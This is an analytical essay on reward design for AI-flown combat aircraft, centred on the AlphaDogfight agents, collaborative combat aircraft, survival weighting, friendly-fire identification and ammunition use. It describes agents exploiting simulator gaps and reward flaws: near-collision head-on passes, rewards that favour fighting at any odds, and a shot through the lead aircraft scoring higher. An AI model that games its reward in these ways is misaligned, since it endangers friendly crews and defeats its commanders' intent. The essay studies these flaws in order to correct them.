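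### Limits, duties and quantities

A learning agent tries to make its total reward as large as possible, but few of the demands on a wingman have that shape.

| What the lead asks | Kind of demand | When the wingman has done enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support from two to three miles away | A band | Anywhere inside it; closer can be as bad as farther |
| Don't hit the lead | A limit | When it never happens |
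| Report fuel at set levels | A duty | When the lead acknowledges |
| Fire only at an identified enemy and within the lead's plan | A permission | When both conditions hold |
| Stop on a knock-it-off call | A duty | When the manoeuvring has stopped |
| Search for other enemies | A continuing duty | Never, though other tasks compete for the time |
| When cleared to attack, shoot the enemy down quickly | A quantity | Never; sooner is better |

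Only the last row closely resembles what the duel agents learned. A wingman gains nothing by reporting bingo fuel ten more times after the first, or by avoiding the lead aircraft by twenty miles instead of one.

The U.S. Air Force handbook also ranks the demands, putting things a pilot has to do ahead of things a pilot would like to do. It gives five basic examples of things a pilot has to do: keep control of the aircraft, never hit the ground, never hit anything in the air, never run out of fuel, and never let anything shot at you hit you. Shooting down the enemy isn't among them. Answering a fuel check on the radio is a lower priority than having the fuel. The handbook gives accomplishing the mission "a high priority", but adds that a pilot who fails to bring the aircraft home has failed at a major part of it.

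A sum of rewards, by contrast, lets a gain in one term offset a penalty in another. Lockheed's selector earned +5 when it had the opponent in its sights from 2,000 feet away, and received a penalty of almost −4 for flying at an altitude of 1,200 feet. The total was about +1, so the reward for the hit outweighed the penalty for flying low as long as the selector stayed on target. That was reasonable in the contest, where 1,200 feet was still legal. If the wingman's list were scored the same way, enough hits could offset a near miss with the lead.

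The word "never" needs some interpretation. A pilot who took the fifth rule literally would refuse to fly in any war. Commanders accept some chance of losing an aircraft, and they set the acceptable risk by deciding how large that chance may be. So a designer can't copy the list into software as absolute prohibitions. Someone has to specify how much risk each "never" allows for each mission.

### Priorities that move during a flight

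The order of the list can change within minutes. A pilot in close formation in cloud at 20,000 feet should worry more about hitting the lead than the ground, as the handbook points out, but those priorities reverse during the descent.

The supporting pilot's priorities change most when the engaged fighter goes from winning to being in danger, which may take only a few seconds. While the engaged fighter is winning, the supporting pilot should watch the surrounding sky and not be "primarily concerned" with getting a shot, unless the engaged pilot asks for help or survival requires it. If an enemy gets behind the engaged fighter, the supporting pilot must manoeuvre for a shot at once.

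Low fuel can also change what a pilot needs to do. The handbook has pilots mentally rehearse what they will do if they reach joker fuel during a fight: take a quick shot, separate, release flares, run, and find the lead. Orders from outside can change the objective altogether, even from destroying a target to observing one. The U.S. Air Force describes diverting a flight from an attack on a fuel depot to a suspected ballistic missile site, either to strike the site or just to watch it.

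Lockheed's flying policies and selector were each trained with reward weights that stayed the same throughout a fight. A designer can instead make the weight on shooting depend on whether an enemy is behind the lead aircraft, but then the agent has to be able to observe who is in danger, and the designer has to anticipate the situation.

### Human wingmen chase kills too

Pilots like shooting down aircraft, and air forces have celebrated aces since the First World War. It would be unfair to compare a learning agent with a wingman who is never tempted to chase a kill. In the 1996 handbook, the U.S. Air Force complains that its fighters keep colliding because two pilots try to attack the same enemy at the same time. It also calls it "unacceptable" to ignore the lead's directions out of personal preference, a rule that would be unnecessary if pilots always obeyed.

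This evidence is suggestive at best, because the handbook gives no count of the collisions and attributes most breakdowns between engaged and supporting fighters to confusion about roles. Two pilots who each believe they are the engaged fighter can end up in the same airspace without either being greedy.

Squadrons work on both problems. Before the flight, the lead briefs who attacks and how the roles change hands. In the air, a supporting pilot who sees an opening says where it is, and the engaged pilot answers "cleared in" or "negative". The supporting pilot remains responsible for avoiding a collision until the exchange is complete. Afterwards, the pilots reconstruct the mission from video, notes and any other records, and compare it with the objectives. According to the handbook, an honest assessment matters more than "winning the debrief". The U.S. Air Force requires debriefs to assess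 the flight critically and offer solutions. Its current F-16 procedures apply this to every mission and include responsibilities and tactical priorities among the required subjects, so a pilot who scored a simulated kill can still be criticized for leaving the lead.

An instructor in a debrief can also object to something nobody had written down beforehand, which a learning algorithm can't do. If the reward has no term for abandoning the lead, an agent can do it repeatedly without being corrected. The former pilot and the officer who reviewed recordings of Lockheed's policies gave the team a debrief of sorts, and the team changed the rewards in response, but the reviewers couldn't tell the agent directly. A human wingman can understand "you left me" after one flight and apply it to situations that look quite different. For Lockheed's agent to learn the same thing, someone would have had to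 add a lead to the simulation, turn the criticism into a formula, and run the training again.

### What changes when the wingman has no pilot

In air combat, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) may act as a sensor, jammer, decoy or missile carrier, and each role requires it to fly differently.

A sensor aircraft can fly ahead with its radar on while the crewed fighter keeps its own off to stay harder to find. The sensor aircraft's job is to detect and report contacts, and a CCA that left its patrol area to chase one would leave a gap in coverage. A jammer has to be in the right place at the right time. In its counterair doctrine, the Air Force notes that planners who need to suppress a missile site only briefly may jam its radars and communications rather than destroy it. The jammer then succeeds if the strike aircraft pass safely. A missile carrier's job is the most like what the duel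 agents do, but it may have to hold its missile for a target that the lead considers more important than the nearest one.

A decoy CCA serves as bait, which reverses a rule for human pilots. In the 1996 handbook, the Air Force tells a pilot under attack to defend at once rather than act as bait for a partner or drag the enemy along behind. If the decoy dodges too well or turns for home too early, the enemy may look for a better target and find the crewed aircraft.

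A CCA costs no more than a third as much as an F-35, so it may be attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander may accept its loss for a sufficient gain. Saving an F-35 and its pilot looks like a sufficient gain, but shooting down a cheap drone does not. The size of the fleet also matters, because at five losses a day, a fleet of 150, roughly the Air Force's goal for the end of the decade, would be gone in a month unless factories replaced the aircraft.

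Pilots will also have to predict what the aircraft will do. Under the 2022 training rules, a crewed aircraft with both radio and visual contact stays at least 1,000 feet from a remotely piloted one, twice the usual minimum between two crewed fighters in mock combat. If communications fail, the crewed pilots assume the drone has lost its control link and move farther away. These rules cover remotely piloted drones, and autonomous aircraft may need different ones. The Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on artificial intelligence uses the CCA as an example and stresses teamwork between people and machines. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, the note is meant to teach airmen the technology's limitations as well as its capabilities.

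The value of a CCA's survival can also change during a single mission. If a CCA carrying the flight's only jammer goes down before the strike aircraft reach their target, every aircraft behind it is more exposed, and the mission may have to stop. The loss is limited to that one airframe if it goes down on the way home, after the others have passed the last missile site.

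## How much does a duel reward make an aircraft value its own survival?

Heron's agent usually began a fight by turning straight toward its opponent. It fired as the two aircraft closed and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation. Against other programs it scored 213 kills and lost its own aircraft 16 times.

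The attack also exposed Heron's aircraft to fire. Heron's Benjamin Bell explains in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that in the exchanges with Lockheed, both aircraft were facing each other and both were doing damage. The contest's scoring didn't discourage this, since an aircraft that won with almost no health left scored the same as an undamaged one.

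Heron's way of picking agents probably favoured the tactic as well. By Brett Darcey's account to Overt Defense, the head-on shooters came out of a league that Heron judged by win rate, and ranking agents by wins makes risk look cheap. Imagine a cautious agent that wins 10 of 100 fights, loses 5 and draws 85, and a bold one that wins 60 and loses 40. The bold agent has six times the win rate, but it also loses eight times as many aircraft. Even if the league counted a draw as half a win, the bold agent would lead by 60 to 52.5. (The numbers are invented, and Darcey doesn't say how the league counted draws.)

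### Why pilots don't attack head-on

Training rules forbid human pilots from practising this attack. The US Air Force requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather or with students in basic training. It also tells pilots to assume that an adversary hasn't seen them and may turn unpredictably. A squadron briefing guide from CNATRA, the US Navy's air training command, forbids gun attacks from head-on or from the side. It requires pilots to break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet, so that they pass no closer than 500 feet.

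The main reason is the risk of collision. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander writes that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to aim, judge the shot, fire and avoid the other aircraft. If the gun is useful from 3,000 feet down to 500, as in the contest, aircraft that cross that range in three seconds are closing at about 830 feet per second. A pilot who kept firing down to 500 feet would have 0.6 seconds to get out of the way. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may also fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

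The contest's damage rule made those last few hundred feet valuable. With steady aim and a constant closing speed, 36 percent of the damage in a head-on pass comes between 1,000 and 500 feet, the range that the Navy's break-off rule forbids. An agent that followed the rule would have given up that damage and gained nothing in its score.

Besides the ban, the difficulty of the shot holds pilots back. The Navy commander thinks a human would have a low chance of hitting anything in those three seconds. Heron's agent repeatedly scored hits in that time, and by the commander's count it made 15 valid gun attacks in its five fights with the human pilot, who made none.

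It also seems that the simulated aircraft couldn't collide. Pope and colleagues don't list collisions among the ways a fight could end, and DeMay and colleagues don't mention them. The best evidence is Lockheed's test results, in which thirteen versions of its agent flew a total of 3,900 fights, 2,600 of them against shooter policies that attack head-on. Every win and loss came from gunfire or from an aircraft going below the minimum altitude. A simulator that registered collisions should have recorded a few among so many close passes, unless it counted them as draws.

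Neither paper fully settles the question. But if aircraft could fly through each other, a pass at 100 feet was as safe for the agents as one at 1,000 feet.

### Gunfire counted as a danger and collisions didn't

The Center for Public Integrity wrote that the AI system "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts", and the Navy commander likewise thought it would spend no attention on self-preservation as it approached the merge. That seems right about collisions but is wrong about gunfire, at least for Lockheed's agent, which at medium range lost as many points for being hit as it earned for hitting its opponent.

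Heron's 16 losses don't show whether its agent had a similar penalty, because an agent that shoots first and accurately tends to stay alive even if its reward doesn't include survival.

Lockheed's reward accounted for the danger of the opponent's gun but not the danger of colliding with the opponent. Only the Control Zone policy had a penalty for closeness, and that penalty was practically zero in a head-on pass. The penalty for being shot at also shrank at very short range, to half its full size at 400 feet and about 0.02 percent of full size at 100 feet. In the last moments of a head-on pass, the agent therefore lost fewer points the closer it came to a collision.

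Lockheed's agent had no reading of its own health, so it couldn't respond to damage by flying more carefully, as a human pilot has good reason to do.

### The indifference-point test

A penalty for being hit shows that survival counts for something, but not how much. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, measure this by comparing a gamble with a safe alternative. They take three outcomes, which are losing the gamble, declining it and winning it, and add up the reward G that an agent would collect in each. At some probability of winning, p, the gamble and the safe alternative score the same:

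G(decline) = p · G(win) + (1 − p) · G(loss)

This is the indifference point, the odds at which an objective rates a gamble and its safe alternative as equally good. Solving for p gives

p = [G(decline) − G(loss)] / [G(win) − G(loss)]

and a designer can compare the answer with the odds that people would accept. If a self-driving car earns 10 points for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing, then p is 0.9. An agent that maximised this reward would set off even if it expected to crash on almost one trip in ten. Few passengers would get in.

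Real rewards did worse than this invented one. Knox and colleagues could do the calculation for nine published driving rewards. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked, so no odds were bad enough to keep the car at home. Even the strictest of the nine would approve of a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

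Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy crash penalty can teach an untrained driving policy never to move, because it crashes on nearly every trip. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. An untrained dogfighter has the same problem, since it loses almost any serious fight it enters, and the same two solutions could work for it.

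### Leaving a fight under Lockheed's reward

A fighter's safe alternative to fighting is to leave, which Lockheed's published formulas penalize heavily. When the opponent is in pursuit, all three flying policies and the selector get −1 at every step for flying directly away. If the aircraft does this for an entire five-minute fight, the selector's discounted penalties total about −100.

Being shot down can lose the selector fewer points than the safe alternative. The selector loses 5 points for each tenth of a second in the opponent's sights. If full health is 1, the contest's gun destroys an aircraft 1,000 feet away in 1.25 seconds. The penalties stop when the fight does, so an agent that points at its opponent, never scores a hit and is shot down in this way ends up with about −59 points. The reward therefore favours fighting at any odds. Knox and colleagues found the same failure in seven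 driving rewards.

At 2,000 feet the gun takes twice as long, so losing scores about −111, slightly worse than leaving, and a clean win scores about +111. The indifference point is then a 5 percent chance of winning, and the selector should accept an exchange even when its estimated chance is that low.

These figures depend on assumptions because Pope and colleagues don't state the value of full health. They trained the shooters with ten times the normal health, and if they did the same for the selector, the penalty for a loss would be much larger. In the contest, leaving the fight could at best lead to a draw, so the penalty for pointing away from the opponent probably helped the agent. But a wingman sometimes has to turn away from an enemy and go home, and a reward like this one would train it not to.

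### What Lockheed's results say about survival

Lockheed picked its final agent by wins minus losses, which amounts to scoring a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If leaving also scores 0, the agent scores better on average by fighting whenever it is more likely to win than lose. Lockheed's first version won 50 and lost 45 of its 100 fights against the Aggressive Shooter, so by this score it should accept that fight every time, even though its chance of surviving five in a row would be 5 percent.

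A commander can put different values on the outcomes. Let V be the value of a kill and C the cost of losing the aircraft, and let p and q be the chances of winning and losing. Fighting is worthwhile only if

pV > qC

which means that C must be less than p/q times V. The ratio p/q is the exchange ratio, the number of enemy aircraft destroyed for each own aircraft lost. The table applies this to version 9b, the one that Lockheed entered, and to Heron's agent in the final.

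| Fights | Wins | Losses | Draws | Fighting pays if C is below | Chance of surviving five such fights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9b against Lockheed's first version | 64 | 15 | 21 | 4.3 V | 44% |
| 9b against the Conservative Shooter | 62 | 26 | 12 | 2.4 V | 22% |
| 9b against the Aggressive Shooter | 65 | 16 | 19 | 4.1 V | 42% |
| 9b, all test fights | 191 | 57 | 52 | 3.4 V | 35% |
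| Heron against Lockheed in the final | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 V | 33% |

Version 9b lost 19 percent of its test fights, so its chance of surviving five independent fights is 0.81⁵, or about 35 percent. A commander who thinks the aircraft is worth three kills should let it fight the first version and the Aggressive Shooter but keep it away from the Conservative Shooter. Wins minus losses is positive against all three opponents, so by that measure the aircraft should fight them all.

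The overall ratio is based on only 57 losses, so with sampling error alone the true value could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.5. The survival figures also assume the aircraft starts every fight fresh, but damage or low fuel would make later fights more dangerous.

On the other hand, about a third of 9b's test fights began with the opponent in the better position, and a wingman with a choice would decline many of those. Leaving isn't safe once an enemy is close behind, so the comparison suits the decision to accept a fight better than decisions made during one. Weaker opponents also change the result a great deal. Against them, Heron had 213 kills for 16 losses, an exchange ratio of about 13, compared with 4 in the final.

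Pope and colleagues envision their agent as a wingman for situations where survival matters most. Losing nearly one fight in five is a poor record for that role, even against strong opponents.

### How much risk should an attritable aircraft take?

Giving survival a low weight can be reasonable. An attritable aircraft is useful because a commander can send it where sending a pilot would be wrong.

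Purchase prices give a rough idea of how much this matters, and Knox and colleagues also propose money as the unit for driving rewards. A CCA costs at most a third as much as an F-35. If it fights an enemy jet worth as much as an F-35, C is at most a third of V, and fighting is worthwhile even if the Air Force loses nearly three aircraft for every kill. If an F-35 fights a drone worth a third as much, C is 3V for the airframe alone. Version 9b's exchange ratio of 3.4 would barely cover the jet and leave almost nothing for the pilot's life.

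By the same reasoning, the head-on gun attack may be a sensible tactic for an uncrewed jet in war. In a collision each side loses one aircraft, which is a good trade when the enemy's costs three times as much and has a pilot in it. With a reward of +1 for a kill and −1 for a loss, the collision would score zero.

Some tasks call for even more risk. Peter Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could shield human pilots by absorbing enemy fire. Such a decoy has no chance of a kill, so under the rule pV > qC it would always leave. The commander's calculation needs an extra term to count the missile the enemy wastes on the decoy.

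None of this fixes the duel score, which always counts losing an aircraft as exactly equal to one kill. That is about right when a drone fights another drone of the same price. It is too high for a cheap drone fighting a crewed jet, and much too low for a crewed jet fighting a cheap drone.

Knox and colleagues face a similar difficulty with cars, because passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians want different things, and their wishes vary by region. They say a designer can either write a separate reward for each context or include the context in what the agent observes, so that a single policy can adapt to it. For a wingman, the second option would mean training with many values of C and telling the agent which one applies.

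### Agents trained to survive

Lockheed has since worked on agents whose only task was to survive. In a project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced research arm, trained agents to dodge missiles. Aerospace America magazine described the project's flights in March 2026.

Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. It hoped that an agent that could handle all the variations could also handle a real aircraft, which should behave like some mixture of them. The best agents moved up to more realistic simulators. At least five reached the last stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California in autumn 2025.

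The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomous flight. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet against a simulated missile until the jet dodged it, was hit, or exceeded its safety limits, at which point the crew took over. Students flew more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*.

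Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling, but some weren't. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalls that one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats before the jet dived. He called the flight "extremely nauseating". An uncrewed aircraft could use such a manoeuvre without making anyone sick.

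In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), the head of Skunk Works, OJ Sanchez, says the aim is to "keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft". He adds that a fully autonomous aircraft could use the same skill. It is harder to say how well the agents evaded missiles, because Aerospace America gives no success rate and some of the missiles were impossible to avoid. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and they agree that it did.

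A reward for survival alone would have the opposite fault from a duel reward. If only survival earns points, no kill can justify extra risk, and the best response to a missile warning may be to abandon the mission. The Have Remy flights couldn't show whether the agents would abandon a mission, because each test ended when the missile hit or missed.

The X-62A has also flown attacks, making 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights during another experiment, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

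Other Lockheed flights, described in Defense Advancement's *AI-Powered Flight Tests for Air-to-Air Missions*, come closer to a wingman's real choice. The agents fought a virtual adversary in what Lockheed calls "offensive and defensive risk postures", with eight test cases per flight. Some cases involved supporting a missile and others defeating one. An aircraft usually has to keep its radar on the target to support its own missile, but it usually has to turn away to escape an incoming one. An agent that faces both demands at once has to give up some of its chance of a kill or of getting home.

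## What happens to friendly aircraft when the reward knows only an enemy?

An aircraft that takes chances in a duel mostly endangers itself. In a formation, its weapons also endanger the friendly aircraft around it. The AlphaDogfight contest couldn't test how the agents would handle that danger. Each fight had only two aircraft, which were enemies, so fratricide (shooting one's own side) was impossible.

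The agents' inputs had the same limitation. The simulator gave each agent precise data on the other aircraft but not which side it was on, which was unnecessary because it was always an enemy. If someone connected a friendly aircraft's data to those inputs, the agent would attack that aircraft. Both aircraft were F-16s, so even an agent that learned to recognise aircraft types would have learned to shoot at F-16s.

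### Two ways to shoot down a friend

Some fratricide happens even when the pilot picks the right target, because a friendly aircraft is in or near the path of the bullets, or in the area where a missile's seeker searches for a target. To prevent this, air forces require a clear avenue of fire, meaning no friendly aircraft may be in or near the path of a shot.

In other cases of fratricide, the pilot mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and intentionally shoots it. A clear avenue of fire does not prevent this, because the friendly aircraft is the target.

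Pilots avoid the geometric failure partly by talking to each other. According to the U.S. Navy's *Engaged/Free Fighter Roles and Responsibilities*, the supporting, or "free," fighter manoeuvres to get a clear shot at the enemy. It can't always do this alone. In its text on air combat manoeuvring, the Navy warns that the supporting pilot may have to call for the engaged fighter to turn away, both to keep it from interfering with a missile shot and to avoid a collision. Whether the path is clear therefore depends on whether the engaged pilot hears the call and what that pilot does next.

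### A shot through the lead

Suppose a flight lead is chasing an enemy from 1,000 feet directly behind it, and the wingman is another 1,000 feet back on the same line. A wingman trained on the reward for Lockheed's Control Zone policy could easily end up there, because that reward is highest directly behind the enemy, where the lead already is. Pope and colleagues describe the control zone as about 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet, so both aircraft would be competing for a space roughly 700 feet across at that distance.

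The wingman's two-degree cone of fire is about 35 feet wide at 1,000 feet, only slightly more than an F-16's wingspan, so the lead nearly fills it. If the contest's damage rule applied to every aircraft in the cone, the lead, at 1,000 feet, would lose health at 0.8 per second, and the enemy, at 2,000 feet, at 0.4. With full health set at 1, the lead would go down after 1.25 seconds and the enemy after 2.5.

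Lockheed's selector would earn 5 points for each tenth of a second of this, for a total of about 111 after discounting. It would lose no points for shooting down the lead. If the wingman instead spent three seconds moving out to the side, with its nose 20 degrees off the enemy, and then took the same shot with a clear path, it would earn about 79 points. The shot through the lead therefore scores higher, even if the enemy is certain to still be there three seconds later.

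A friendly aircraft beyond the target is also in danger, which matters for policies that attack head-on. The table compares three shots under the same assumptions.

| Wingman's shot | Distance to enemy | Distance to lead | Enemy's loss of health per second | Lead's loss of health per second | Selector's reward for the hit, per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From behind, with the lead in between | 2,000 ft | 1,000 ft | 0.4 | 0.8 | +5 |
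| From in front, with the lead beyond the enemy | 1,500 ft | 2,500 ft | 0.6 | 0.2 | +5 |
| From the side, with the lead outside the cone | 2,000 ft | any | 0.4 | 0 | +5 |

Real bullets travel past the contest's 3,000-foot limit, and missiles go much farther, so in combat the avenue of fire has to be clear well beyond the target.

Flying in formation gives crewed fighters some protection from friendly fire, because a supporting pilot at the recommended distance is unlikely to have the lead aircraft in the gunsight. The duel reward pulls the wingman out of that position, so the agent would lose this protection too.

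### DARPA's two-against-one simulations

DARPA put a friendly aircraft into the simulation in February 2021, six months after the finals. TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* (2021) describes the event, called Scrimmage 1, in which two F-16s flown by AI worked together against one enemy. They had a missile for longer ranges as well as the gun. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, says it extended the contest's simulator to fights of up to two against two and added missiles and "safety considerations".

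According to TWZ, DARPA's Daniel Javorsek said the new fights let the agency assess how the agents handled "clear avenues of fire restrictions set up to prevent fratricide". He called this "exceedingly important" in a confusing environment that includes a crewed fighter. So DARPA was testing for the geometric problem within months of the contest.

DARPA didn't disclose what the enemy aircraft was, and neither account gives the scores, the number of fights, or how often an agent fired with its partner in the way. They also don't explain how the restriction worked. It may have been a penalty in the reward, a rule in the simulator that blocked unsafe shots, or a check that the evaluators made afterwards. The difference matters because an agent may never learn to stop lining up unsafe shots if the simulator blocks them.

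Neither account mentions a test of whether the AI could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Javorsek did warn that some earlier AI systems failed outside simulation because they were "over-reliant on digital artifacts from the simulation environment". Friend labels that are always correct would be one such artifact.

### Two friendly-fire investigations

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had a clear line of fire. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes what went wrong before they fired.

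The pilots of the F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone didn't know that the Black Hawks were in it, but the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that was supposed to identify unknown aircraft there, did. The F-15 pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically, failed, and reported this to the AWACS twice, but its crew didn't tell them about the Black Hawks. Each pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters, but was unlikely to see their markings at that speed and distance. The lead took them for Iraqi Hinds. The wingman couldn't positively identify them but didn't tell the lead.

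Backing up the lead is part of a wingman's ordinary job, and here it would have meant admitting over the radio that he was unsure. The pilots also didn't report the unknown aircraft to the command staff aboard the AWACS, although their orders required it. Officials from the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency. About a week before the shootdown, the director of air operations had reminded fighter pilots of their duty to report to the command staff, after F-15 pilots at first ignored the staff's instructions to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft.

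The Defense Department and the Air Force responded with hundreds of corrective actions. One was to put the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily air tasking order, the schedule of missions. This probably would have done more to protect the 26 people than making the pilots any more eager to avoid killing friends.

In the second case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was approaching the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman to land. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been firing at the ships. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

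In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames a lack of training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more details from the investigation:

- The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it had no part in planning the attack on Yemen that came just before.
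- Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, wasn't working, and the sailors on watch didn't know.
- The datalink for sharing aircraft positions had been dropping out for days.
- The crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

Investigators still faulted the commanding officer. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

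In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es while Iran was attacking Kuwait with aircraft, missiles and drones (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*). All six crew members survived. According to later reports that officials hadn't confirmed, a single Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles (Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*).

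On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The finding is preliminary, and Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it isn't clear whether anything hit the jet. Before Central Command's statement, a US official told CNN that such near misses were common there. Crews defending ships have to fly close to drones and missiles, the official said, "so it's hard to tell what's what" (repeated in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*).

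The Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The new term describes mistaken identity quite well, but it poorly describes cases where a friendly aircraft drifts into the path of a correctly aimed shot.

A handful of cases can't show what share of fratricide comes from each cause, and the F-16 case may yet turn out to have been a geometric failure. But in both cases with full investigations, people fired at the target they meant to hit. They had misidentified it, and others who could have corrected them didn't do so in time.

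### Why a penalty doesn't teach identification

The obvious fix is to penalise an agent for hitting a friendly aircraft. This could prevent the shot through the lead aircraft, because the simulator tracks the lead's position and the agent can learn not to point its gun there. Researchers have trained agents with such penalties.

Identification is different because the hard part is deciding what to do when unsure. Let p be the probability that an unknown aircraft is hostile, V the harm from letting a hostile one go, and F the harm from hitting a friend. Shooting is better than holding fire only if

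pV > (1 − p)F

which means that p must be greater than F / (F + V). If F is 20 times V, the agent should shoot only when it is more than 95 percent sure. The threshold falls when waiting is more dangerous. If the contact may be a missile heading for an aircraft carrier, V could be as large as F, and 50 percent would be enough. This is one reason why the Gettysburg's crew had a harder decision than the F-15 pilots, who hurried although officials from their operation saw no need to.

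In a simulation that labels every aircraft correctly, p is always 0 or 1, so the agent learns to shoot enemies and spare friends for any positive V and F. Raising F from 1 to 1,000 would not change which aircraft it attacks. Even if the agent went through 10,000 simulated fights without hitting a friend, its designers would still not know what it does when it is only 90 percent sure that an aircraft is an enemy.

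The simulation therefore has to include labels that are unreliable in realistic ways. Suppose an unknown aircraft is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and it doesn't answer an IFF query. Enemies never answer. If friends answer 99 percent of the time, the aircraft is about 99 percent likely to be hostile (1 / 1.01). If the system fails to get an answer from friends 30 percent of the time, the figure is only 77 percent (1 / 1.3). With a threshold of 95 percent, the agent should shoot in the first case and hold fire in the second, although it observes only silence in both. An agent trained with IFF that nearly always works would shoot in both cases, as would a crew who didn't know that their IFF was broken.

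A CCA that received the AWACS's list of friendly aircraft directly wouldn't have needed anyone to mention the Black Hawks. But it would need a working datalink, and the Gettysburg's datalink was failing. It would also need an accurate list, and penalizing the wingman can't make the people who write the list more careful.

The Air Force could also leave identification to the human lead and have the CCA attack only what the lead designates. The agent would then make no identification mistakes of its own, but it would repeat the lead's. In 1994 the lead made the wrong identification, and an obedient wingman would have attacked too. A wingman that reported its doubt would have helped, but a reward for hits gives an agent no reason to learn to do this.

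## What do fuel and weapons cost an agent that pays for neither?

The gun in the AlphaDogfight contest never ran out of ammunition. Pope and colleagues list everything the simulator reported to an agent, from rudder position to engine thrust, and ammunition isn't on the list. The human pilot apparently had no round counter either, since DeMay and colleagues' labelled picture of his display doesn't include one. The simulator did track fuel, but Lockheed's reward had no term for saving it.

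### Five seconds of fire

A real F-16 fires 100 rounds a second from a drum that holds 511, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *F-16 Gatling Gun System*, so it can fire for about 5.1 seconds in total. The fact sheet from WADS, an Air National Guard unit, gives a rounded figure of 500 rounds. The table compares this firing time with the contest's damage rule, assuming that full health is 1 and that the gun fires for as long as the opponent is in the cone.

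| Distance | Time to destroy the opponent | Rounds fired | Kills from one full drum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 ft | 1 s | 100 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 ft | 1.25 s | 125 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 ft | 2.5 s | 250 | 2.0 |
| 2,500 ft | 5 s | 500 | 1.0 |
| 2,900 ft | 25 s | 2,500 | 0.2 |

These figures show how freely the agents could fire their gun in the game. They don't predict how much ammunition a real kill takes, because simulated health doesn't model bullets and a few hits can bring down a real aircraft. Full health may also have been lower than 1. Pope and colleagues mention that fights sometimes ended one step after the first hit, which is hard to reconcile with a full health of 1. If full health were 0.5, every time in the table would be halved, but a kill from 2,900 feet would still need more than two drums.

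Lockheed made ammunition even less of a constraint when it trained its two shooter policies with ten times the normal health. If normal health was 1, a gun kill then took at least ten seconds of firing, about twice as long as a real F-16 can fire before it runs out of ammunition.

The reward also favoured long bursts. Lockheed's selector earned points for time on target and nothing extra for the kill. Destroying an opponent from 2,000 feet takes 250 rounds and earns about 111 points after discounting. From 2,800 feet it takes 1,250 rounds, fired over 12.5 seconds, and earns about 315 points. Few opponents would stay in the line of fire that long, so the agent can't have earned the higher score often. But a reward that almost triples when the agent fires five times as many rounds is poorly suited to an aircraft with limited ammunition.

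Heron's head-on attack would also have used much of a real gun's ammunition. Under the contest's rule, a kill takes about 2.5 seconds of fire, or 245 rounds, with perfect aim and a closing speed of 830 feet per second. Two such passes would nearly empty the drum. The agent made 15 gun attacks on the human pilot, an average of three per fight, so a full drum would allow about 1.7 seconds of fire for each.

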